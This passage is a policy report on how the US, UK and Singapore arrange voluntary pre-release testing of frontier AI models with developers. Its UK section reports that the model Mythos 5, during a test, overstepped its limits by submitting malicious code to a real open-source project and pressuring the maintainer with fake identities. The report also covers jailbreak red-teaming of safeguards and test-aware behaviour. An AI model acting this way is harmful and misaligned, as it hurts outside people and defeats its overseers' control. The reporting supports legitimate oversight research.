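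The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The American testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and they warned that a better-adjusted version might perform better. Testers with pre-release access could therefore underestimate the final model, since they may have only a short time with an unfinished one.

The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the release, which gave the company a chance to act on them. It isn't clear whether OpenAI also read a draft of the public report or could ask for changes. It is normal and useful for a company to check a draft for factual errors and trade secrets, but letting it remove an embarrassing result would be much closer to capture. Outsiders can't tell the two apart without knowing the review rules.

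The institutes did publish unflattering results. A month earlier, they had reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and these worked in most cases. An agreement signed with Anthropic less than three months before evidently didn't stop the American institute from reporting a weakness in the company's model.

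### The agreements of May 2026

NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Five developers therefore have publicly announced agreements.

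The two announcements emphasise different things:

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with the two earlier agreements renegotiated |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Main subject | Safety risks and ways to reduce them | Capabilities that affect national security, and the state of international competition |
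| Other participants | The British institute, on feedback to the companies | Experts from across the US government |
| Setting | Not specified | Can include classified facilities |

This comparison is based on press releases, and the agreements themselves may have changed less or more. For example, the 2026 announcement doesn't mention Britain, but joint work may have continued. Supplying models with weaker safeguards may not have been new either. NIST described companies as "frequently" doing this, which suggests that the practice had already begun.

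The change of subject probably affects what the center looks for. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen would fit either a broad program of safety research or one focused on national security, but a test of whether it gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English would fit the broad program much better. The Foundation's tools are closer to the medical advice test.

Classified testing has a similar trade-off. The public is likely to learn least from the tests that are most useful for judging a weapons risk. Experts on biological weapons can compare a model's answers with secret information, which they couldn't do on a company's ordinary servers, but they can't publish much of what they find.

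By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST gave the total but did not list the models or the results. It said the agreements help drive "voluntary product improvements" but gave no example. A list of serious problems that companies had fixed, even one that didn't name the companies, would be good evidence that the testing works.

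### What the public can't read

Neither announcement includes the text of an agreement. The most important missing terms cover disagreements between the center and the company. Outsiders don't know how much notice a company must give before a release, whether it can stop the center from publishing a result, or how either side can end the agreement.

The Foundation's membership agreements are also private, but the five American agreements have no overarching public document like the Foundation's charter. Google could have better terms than Anthropic, and neither the public nor Anthropic would necessarily know.

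The center's findings have also been harder to see since the summer of 2026. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) covered a report that the administration had told the center to stop publishing assessments of leading models' capabilities. ABC News reported that Congress began asking about the lack of published assessments in August. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

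OpenAI's request fits poorly with a simple account of capture, in which companies try to weaken the body that tests them. It doesn't rule capture out, because a respected but voluntary tester could also help OpenAI argue against binding rules. The reported order to stop publishing came from the administration, and there is no public evidence that a company asked for it. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires action by the industry, so if no company asked for the order, it would be secrecy rather than capture, though the public loses the information in either case.

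The center's independence from politicians is also in doubt. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Reuters, again citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science and technology office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. The three center officials due to move to the White House would report to the two men.

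A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Some observers think the move could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, ABC News reported. Critics fear that officials might change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. They have no published example of this, but outsiders could not easily find one now that the reports have stopped.

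### The classified framework

The agreements now exist alongside a newer voluntary testing programme run largely by the security agencies. President Trump created the programme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the programme works. A small group of agencies develops secret benchmarks for a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for a "covered frontier model". If it has, participating developers are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which include operators of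 critical infrastructure. Other companies and the public get the model later.

Accounts of the 30 days differ. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) counts them back from the wider release. On that reading, the trusted partners could be using the model while the government was still examining it.

The order gave NIST and several other agencies 60 days to act. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but it didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

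The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The center has a role in this framework, but it isn't clear how the framework affects the five agreements or whether one test can satisfy both the framework and the agreements.

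The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the "covered" label. Publishing detailed cyber tests could also give attackers ideas. But these reasons don't explain why the government can't publish the procedure, or a general description of what the thresholds mean.

The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without an outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

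It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because none exist. The danger of favouritism seems greatest in choosing these partners. Early access to a powerful model could help a company find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals do, and give it a lead over competitors. An official who can grant that advantage without published criteria has something valuable to trade, much like the favours in Stigler's account of regulation. Publishing the criteria wouldn't reveal anything about the tests.

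### How the consortium works

The consortium that NIST created in February 2024 is a more open way for the US government to work with industry. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026.

To join the original consortium, an organisation wrote to NIST describing the expertise, data, models or other resources it could contribute. If NIST accepted it, the organisation signed a cooperative research and development agreement. Federal laboratories have used these agreements since the 1980s to work with outsiders. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay its partners. NIST could make other arrangements for bodies that the law prevents from signing such an agreement.

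Members of the original consortium worked in five groups, which covered generative AI risk management, synthetic content (such as fake images), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Their work overlaps with the Foundation's much more than the bilateral tests do. A bank that joined the red-teaming group could discuss methods with a university and a model developer without anyone sharing an unreleased model.

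Consortium members contribute to guidance, but NIST decides what to publish and issues it under its own name. It is therefore hard to identify anything as the consortium's own work or to trace a sentence to a particular company. Public consultation provides a partial check. In July 2024, for example, the institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models and invited anyone to comment. Consortium members could argue for changes both privately and publicly, while non-members could do so only publicly.

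NIST also sets the terms of membership. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new version of their agreement, which dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and listed "reducing ideological bias" among its priorities. Members could accept the new terms or leave. The companies might have wanted some of these changes, but the new language closely followed the new president's policies, so the main outside influence on the consortium's direction in this case seems to have been political.

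### Who belongs to it

NIST's first list of consortium members, from February 2024, has about 225 entries. The version NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has about 190, including a few universities that appear more than once. Turnover was high, with members both leaving and joining between the two lists.

Several groups that represent workers, consumers or minorities are no longer on the consortium's list. They include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American trade union federation), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, and the education fund of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. No trade union is on the current list. Stanford, Princeton and three organizations that support open AI research (Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI) are also no longer listed.

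The defence industry has a larger presence. Northrop Grumman and Palantir were members from the beginning, and Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and part of General Dynamics have since joined. Other newcomers include xAI, Oracle, and several firms that test AI, such as Gray Swan and Irregular.

The lists don't give reasons for the departures, and some organisations may have lost interest or ceased to exist separately. For example, Cisco, which is also a member, bought Robust Intelligence, a start-up that is no longer listed, in 2024. Some public-interest groups have also joined, including Black in AI, the World Privacy Forum and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the Center for Democracy and Technology have stayed.

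Still, the direction fits the center's move towards national security. It also shows a weakness of judging a membership body by how many kinds of organisation it admits, because a consortium can keep a long and varied list while losing most of the members who would raise a particular subject, such as AI's effect on workers.

Five of the eight companies with votes at the Foundation also belong to the US consortium: Amazon (counted for its cloud business), Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. The other three, Dell, Red Hat and Resaro, aren't listed as consortium members. OpenAI, Meta and Cohere belong to both bodies, while Anthropic is apparently only in the consortium. The Chinese developers that joined the Foundation aren't on the consortium's list.

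### Members' powers in the two bodies

The main differences between consortium members and the Foundation's premier members are these:

| | Foundation's premier members | NIST consortium members |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Nine, including IMDA | About 190 |
| Classes of member | Premier members vote, and general members don't | One list with no separate classes |
| Votes | One each on the governing committee | No published voting rights |
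| Rules | A public charter that six of the nine can amend | An agreement whose terms NIST can revise |
| Influence on tools and guidance | Formal guidance on strategy and the product roadmap | Expertise and comments on work that NIST publishes |

A consortium member is therefore closer to a general member of the Foundation than to a premier member. Google would be one of 190 members in the consortium, compared with having one of nine votes in the Foundation.

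In practice, the developers in the consortium have more access to the center than other members do. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each also have a testing agreement, which gives them regular contact with the center's technical staff. A member such as a housing charity has only the consortium. If Google disliked a proposed way of measuring cyber capabilities, it could object in a working group, in a public consultation, and during tests of its own model, where the charity might never hear about the objection.

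The inequality among the Foundation's members is easier to see because the charter states it. The US consortium's membership list has no tiers and doesn't show which members have a closer relationship with the government, so readers have to look for that in separate announcements.

Consortium membership doesn't seem to discourage criticism. The Federation of American Scientists is a member and still published its objections to the classified framework. The federation recommends using research centers run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University as outside assessors. These four organizations are all members too, so the government could make better use of its existing relationships by having the centers check the NSA's work.

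### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is mostly about how companies should check themselves, while the testing agreements let the government examine models.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

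1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use. They should also ensure that models don't break into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

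The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed some dates with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

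| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an outside auditor, and announced a plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The commitment on board meetings is weaker, since the companies only "will aim" to hold them, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

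The auditors will check a company's safeguards, for example by testing whether an alarm goes off when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. The center tries to find out how much damage the model could do if it got out. A government would want both kinds of information, because a model can be very dangerous or fairly harmless however well the company's alarms work.

The published commitments give the government only a small part in the audits. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the published summaries include no requirement that the company publish the report or send it to the center. In November, ABC News reported that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance. The task force provided dates at its December meeting, but officials would still need to see the audits to know whether the controls work, because confirming that each company has hired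 an auditor would show them very little.

The companies also choose their own auditors, and the published terms don't specify the qualifications or independence an auditor needs. Possible candidates include the accounting firms and specialist evaluators in NIST's consortium, such as METR and Apollo Research. An American developer could pick a strict auditor or a lenient one, and outsiders would have trouble telling which. Singapore's accreditation programme at least gives buyers an outside opinion on a tester's competence, although the process has its own conflicts of interest.

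The accord and the testing agreements don't cover all the same companies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI's owner are in both groups. Microsoft has a testing agreement but didn't sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but aren't among the five developers with announced testing agreements. Meta could therefore meet every deadline without giving the center a model before release, unless it has an unannounced agreement.

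The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, much like the consortium. But they are six large companies, a narrower group than either the consortium, which includes universities, banks and civil rights groups, or the Foundation's governing committee, which includes IMDA and a specialist tester. According to Mascellino, the signatories acknowledge in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress does so, the minimum standards that the companies write for themselves by the end of January could become the starting point for the legislation.

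## UK agreements with developers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers to give it unreleased models voluntarily. Unlike the US government, the British government has published the full text of three memoranda with developers. But these are mostly about public services, science and infrastructure. The institute's terms for testing models are still private.

### How the institute gained access

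At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several other developers backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same month. The plan was voluntary, so a company that withheld its model from testing would face no penalty.

Progress was slow at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had yet to let the institute test a model before release. A developer in a hurry to launch has little reason to wait for a government, especially if other governments may then ask for the same thing. The institute's first published results fit Politico's account, since according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* they came from tests in April 2024 on models that were already public. The institute may also have tested unreleased models without publishing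 the results. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that their company, Google DeepMind, has worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023, but they don't specify whether the early tests took place before release.

At the start of April 2024, shortly before Politico's report, Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described the agreement as following through on commitments from the summit. The agreement also meant a developer could deal with both governments at once, as OpenAI did with o1 in late 2024. The institute has since tested other models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and, according to AISI, a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Early access now seems fairly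 regular for these two companies, but they still choose which models to submit.

### What the memoranda commit each side to

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent department, signed all three memoranda in 2025. The first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), was published in February, on the day the institute dropped "safety" from its name. It mainly covers using AI to help people find government information and services online. In its single clause on testing, the two sides agree to continue their research on AI's capabilities and security risks "through Anthropic's partnership with AI Security Institute".

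DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. OpenAI (2025) described it as focused on AI's economic and social benefits, and much of it concerns data centres and the use of AI in government and business. OpenAI and the government agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, so OpenAI could keep to the memorandum without starting one.

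The most specific of the three is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published in December 2025. The company agrees to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, exchange information about signs of accelerating progress and new security risks, and do joint research. It will also give British scientists priority access to its scientific tools and try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

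| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Work with the institute | Existing research will continue | May include a new information-sharing programme | Joint research and priority technical access |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Binding in law | No | No | No |
| Pre-release access promised | No | No | Not explicitly |
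| Rules on publishing test results | None | None | None |
| Procedure for leaving early | None | None | None |

The government promises the companies little in return. It doesn't agree to buy their products, and its memorandum with Google creates no financial commitments for either side. DSIT also states in the memorandum that taking part won't help or harm Google when it competes for government contracts.

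"Priority technical access" could mean anything from Google giving the institute a model a month before release, with its safeguards switched off, to Google providing a fast connection to a model that the public can already use. Either would arguably satisfy the memorandum, but only the first would let the institute warn Google about a dangerous ability before customers had the model.

The lack of rules on publication matters just as much. Outsiders can't tell from the memoranda whether a company may read a draft report, ask for changes or stop the institute from publishing. None of the three texts is legally binding, so a company that disliked a report could presumably stop cooperating immediately without breaking a contract. The company would lose some goodwill and the institute's help in finding faults, but the institute would lose access to the company's models.

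### The agreements that aren't public

The three memoranda probably aren't the agreements under which the institute tests models. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI each refer to an existing partnership with the institute but don't describe its terms. All three are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so they don't change what the parties have agreed elsewhere. A company could therefore have a voluntary public memorandum and a private contract that strictly limits what the institute can disclose.

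Google DeepMind has a second memorandum, on research, which the company and AISI announced on the day DSIT published the main one. According to Isaac and Larter, it covers shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, joint publications, and work on monitoring models' reasoning, on models' social and emotional effects, and on the economy. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it more briefly and says the research builds on their existing work on testing. Neither announcement includes the memorandum's text, and the rules for the existing testing could be in another document.

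The public memoranda also show how closely the British government mixes testing with its other business. DSIT wanted Google's help in bringing AI into public services and OpenAI's help with infrastructure, while its own institute was looking for faults in both companies' models. In Google's memorandum, both sides say they don't intend to create conflicts of interest over future government purchases. This statement doesn't cover testing, so it wouldn't help an official deciding whether to publish a serious fault in Gemini during talks about a government version. There is no public evidence that such a case has arisen. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, where it would face the same difficulty alongside a taskforce that promotes AI in the public sector.

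### A round of safeguard testing

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI uses its access. In May 2025, the institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in the then-unreleased ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests.

OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. Criminals would have had none of these advantages, so the institute could find faults faster, and could find some that criminals would probably never find.

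In each round, the institute attacked a prototype and told OpenAI which attacks had worked, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before the next round. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain the programs that flag dangerous content. Private reporting can lead to quick fixes, as it did that summer when the American center found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

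OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, each with a system card, which describes a new model's safety tests. On 12 September, four months after the testing began, OpenAI described the whole collaboration. The public learned from this account roughly how many reports the institute had made and what kinds of fixes followed. OpenAI also relayed the institute's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, the institute could still get past the full system, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first.

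OpenAI didn't disclose how serious each weakness was or how many it had fixed before launch. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which accompanied OpenAI's post and a similar one by Anthropic, contains no findings and refers readers to the two companies' websites. So the public learned about a government body's tests mainly from the companies it had tested.

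Keeping a weakness secret makes sense until the company fixes it. After that, the institute could publish how many serious faults it found, how many the company fixed before release, and how long the fixes took, without explaining how the attacks worked.

### The test that went wrong in July 2026

The institute has disclosed much more about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been running a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with seven models and 122 runs. In ten runs, AI agents had acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

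In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and acknowledged its own mistakes. It had deliberately left internet access on, had no monitoring designed for watching the exercise live, and hadn't reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, which made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Anthropic responded that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

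### The October report on Mythos 5

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. If this was a genuine mistake, the main lesson would be that the institute had designed the test poorly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it was for the institute, and published their findings on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

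The researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it submitted the malicious code, this time in a simulation without internet access. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

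With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An honest mistake can't easily explain this. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", settling on whatever conclusion let it finish the task.

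They also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for each of the other six. Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the researchers declined to credit Anthropic with fixing the problem.

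The comparison between developers is less reliable than these figures suggest. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real setting. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, also ran the simulations for every model, including itself. This doesn't seem to have helped Mythos 5, but a model from another developer might have produced scenarios that GPT-6 Astra called fabricated less often.

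### What the report says about the institute's independence

The report is good evidence that a body reliant on voluntary access can publish damaging findings about a partner. The institute named the model, ranked it worst of eight, and rejected the explanation that would most conveniently have excused its behaviour. It did this using access the public doesn't have, including to the models' full reasoning and to versions with the cyber safeguards switched off.

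The circumstances made publication easier, though. Mythos 5 had acted in public against real people, and the institute had told GitHub, which hosted the project, so the story could easily have come out anyway. The institute also had an interest in showing that its own errors weren't the whole explanation. By October, Anthropic had newer models with better results, so a bad report on Mythos 5 probably hurt the company less than one on its latest model would have.

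Anthropic also cooperated. The two organisations discussed their findings and agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which it acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The institute is also giving the transcripts to METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an independent review. Both organisations deserve credit for this, but it remains unclear what the institute would do if a company objected to publication, or whether the company could prevent it.

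A report on GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence in one respect, because the institute tested the model before its release and entirely in simulation, so outsiders could not otherwise have learned what happened. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports that the model attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had already included a section on the institute's alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September. OpenAI did not end the relationship after the institute's report. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which again covers tests with the cyber safeguards disabled.

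None of this shows how often the institute withholds a finding. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the institute had evaluated 22 unnamed models but published only two detailed evaluations, though it has published more since. The institute may keep a result private because it would help attackers, because it was unremarkable, or because a company objected, and outsiders can't tell which. The public record would look the same if the institute had suppressed ten reports as bad as the one on Mythos 5. A list of completed tests, with a reason for each unpublished one, would help show how often this happens, even without the models' names.

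### Inspect

The institute shares its software more openly than its agreements. In May 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source program for building and running tests of AI models. Inspect is roughly the British counterpart of Singapore's Moonshot, but the institute built it to test models rather than applications.

A test in Inspect consists mainly of a dataset of tasks, a solver that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer that marks the results. If a university wanted to know whether a model can repair faulty code, the dataset would contain faulty programs, the solver might let the model run each program and try several repairs, and the scorer would check whether the repaired version works. Another team could keep the dataset and scorer but give the model better tools to measure how much they improve its results.

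The institute develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, an outside software group. It has also worked with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, on a public collection of ready-made tests that anyone can contribute to. Company employees can also propose changes to the code on GitHub. Their contributions would be hard to count because many GitHub users don't name their employer. But outsiders can read the proposals and see which ones the developers accepted, which they can't do with the offers Moonshot receives by email.

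Companies can also contribute whole tools. The simulations of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra used Petri, a program that Anthropic released in 2025 and that Meridian Labs now offers for use with Inspect. The institute was therefore testing Anthropic's model partly with software Anthropic had created. This is less worrying because competitors can inspect Petri's code and the institute used Petri to publish results that embarrassed Anthropic.

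Inspect is an example of a government building open testing tools with companies' help, without making the companies members or giving them votes. Company staff can suggest changes but have no formal say over what the institute builds next, whereas the Foundation's premier members have a formal say over what it builds. Even with Inspect, the institute needs a developer's permission to test a model before its release.

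## Singapore's direct agreements with Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws across all the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, and Singapore's government wasn't one of them. The digital ministry acknowledged to Parliament on 5 May that it couldn't test Mythos itself (MDDI, 2026). It was judging the risk from published evaluations, cyber threat intelligence, and its contacts with AI companies and with partners who had access.

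Opposition MP Louis Chua asked whether the government was seeking direct access and what its partnerships had achieved. Tan Kiat How, the minister who answered, stressed the broader trend in AI over any single model, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). He said Singapore was working with AI companies and others to get early access where possible.

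By 12 June the government had agreements with three American companies. It had probably begun negotiating the first two agreements before the debate, since it announced them only 15 days later.

### What the agreements contain

The partnership with Google, announced on 20 May, extends one from 2022. Most of it is about using Google's technology, according to MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026). Google DeepMind will train researchers to use its AI tools for science, Google Cloud's engineers will help companies adopt AI agents, and the education ministry will work with Google on AI for teaching.

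The safety work is narrower. Google DeepMind is researching safety benchmarks with IMDA and MLCommons, the consortium whose benchmark Moonshot already uses. The new benchmarks will cover several languages and kinds of input, so they might, for example, test how a model responds to an insulting picture with a Malay caption. Google, IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency also wrote a paper on agents that operate a web browser for their users. It draws on the four organisations' trials and recommends ways for agents to safely do jobs such as software testing.

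OpenAI's memorandum, signed with MDDI on the same day, is almost entirely commercial. MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment at more than S$300 million, though EDB notes that OpenAI gave no timeframe for the money. OpenAI will open an applied AI lab, its first outside the United States, and expand it to more than 200 roles over the next few years. It will also train software engineers and help teachers, start-ups and small businesses use AI. The ministry's release mentions neither model testing nor early access.

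Microsoft signed with IMDA rather than the ministry, on 12 June. Its memorandum is the only one of the three that is mainly about safety, and TechNode Global lists three areas of work:

- **Joint research:** IMDA and Microsoft will study agents and develop methods, tools and benchmarks for testing models, including in different languages.
- **Information sharing:** they will exchange research findings and governance practices, and may pass some of this on to others.
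- **Trusted access:** with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other agencies, they will explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models, for purposes such as safety testing.

For the third area, IMDA and Microsoft plan a white paper on what government agencies and infrastructure operators need and what model providers would have to consider. A power company, for example, might want to spend a few weeks using a new model to check its own systems. The developer would want to know who there could use the model and what would happen if someone leaked it.

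| | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | MDDI | MDDI | IMDA |
| Safety content | Benchmarks with IMDA and MLCommons, and a paper on agents | None mentioned | Joint research, information sharing and a framework for trusted access |
| Commercial content | AI for schools, researchers and businesses | More than S$300 million, a lab and over 200 roles | None mentioned |
| Pre-release access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | To be explored |

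Singapore has published press releases about these agreements but apparently not the texts. The companies' wishes are probably not the only reason, since Britain has published its memoranda with Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Australia also published the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026 (Australian Government (2026)). The British texts are vague on testing, and Singapore's may be too, but outsiders can't check.

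### What membership had not supplied

Google and Microsoft already had votes at the Foundation when they made these agreements, and OpenAI was a general member. The Foundation's charter does not require members to show anyone an unreleased model. For example, Google can help choose the Foundation's next benchmark without letting the Foundation run it on the next version of Gemini.

The Foundation would also be an awkward place to handle such a model, because the developer's competitors sit on its governing committee. Officials could keep the results from the committee, but they would then in effect be running a bilateral agreement inside a membership body.

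Microsoft was a slightly odd choice of partner for work on frontier access because it isn't a leading frontier developer. IMDA's explanation, reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026), is that Microsoft has its own models and also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud. That makes it useful for comparing models already on sale. But a cloud company presumably can't share a model that another developer is still withholding, which was Singapore's difficulty with Mythos. Microsoft has relevant experience, since it has signed similar agreements with the American and British testing bodies.

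### The US order of 12 June

On the day IMDA and Microsoft signed their agreement, the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the public model and Mythos 5 as the more capable cybersecurity system beneath it.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, even one of its own employees. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos.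 Officials had already failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). On 26 June the department let it supply Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" (CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026)). There were more than 100 of them, all American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

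The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Stanciuc reported that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

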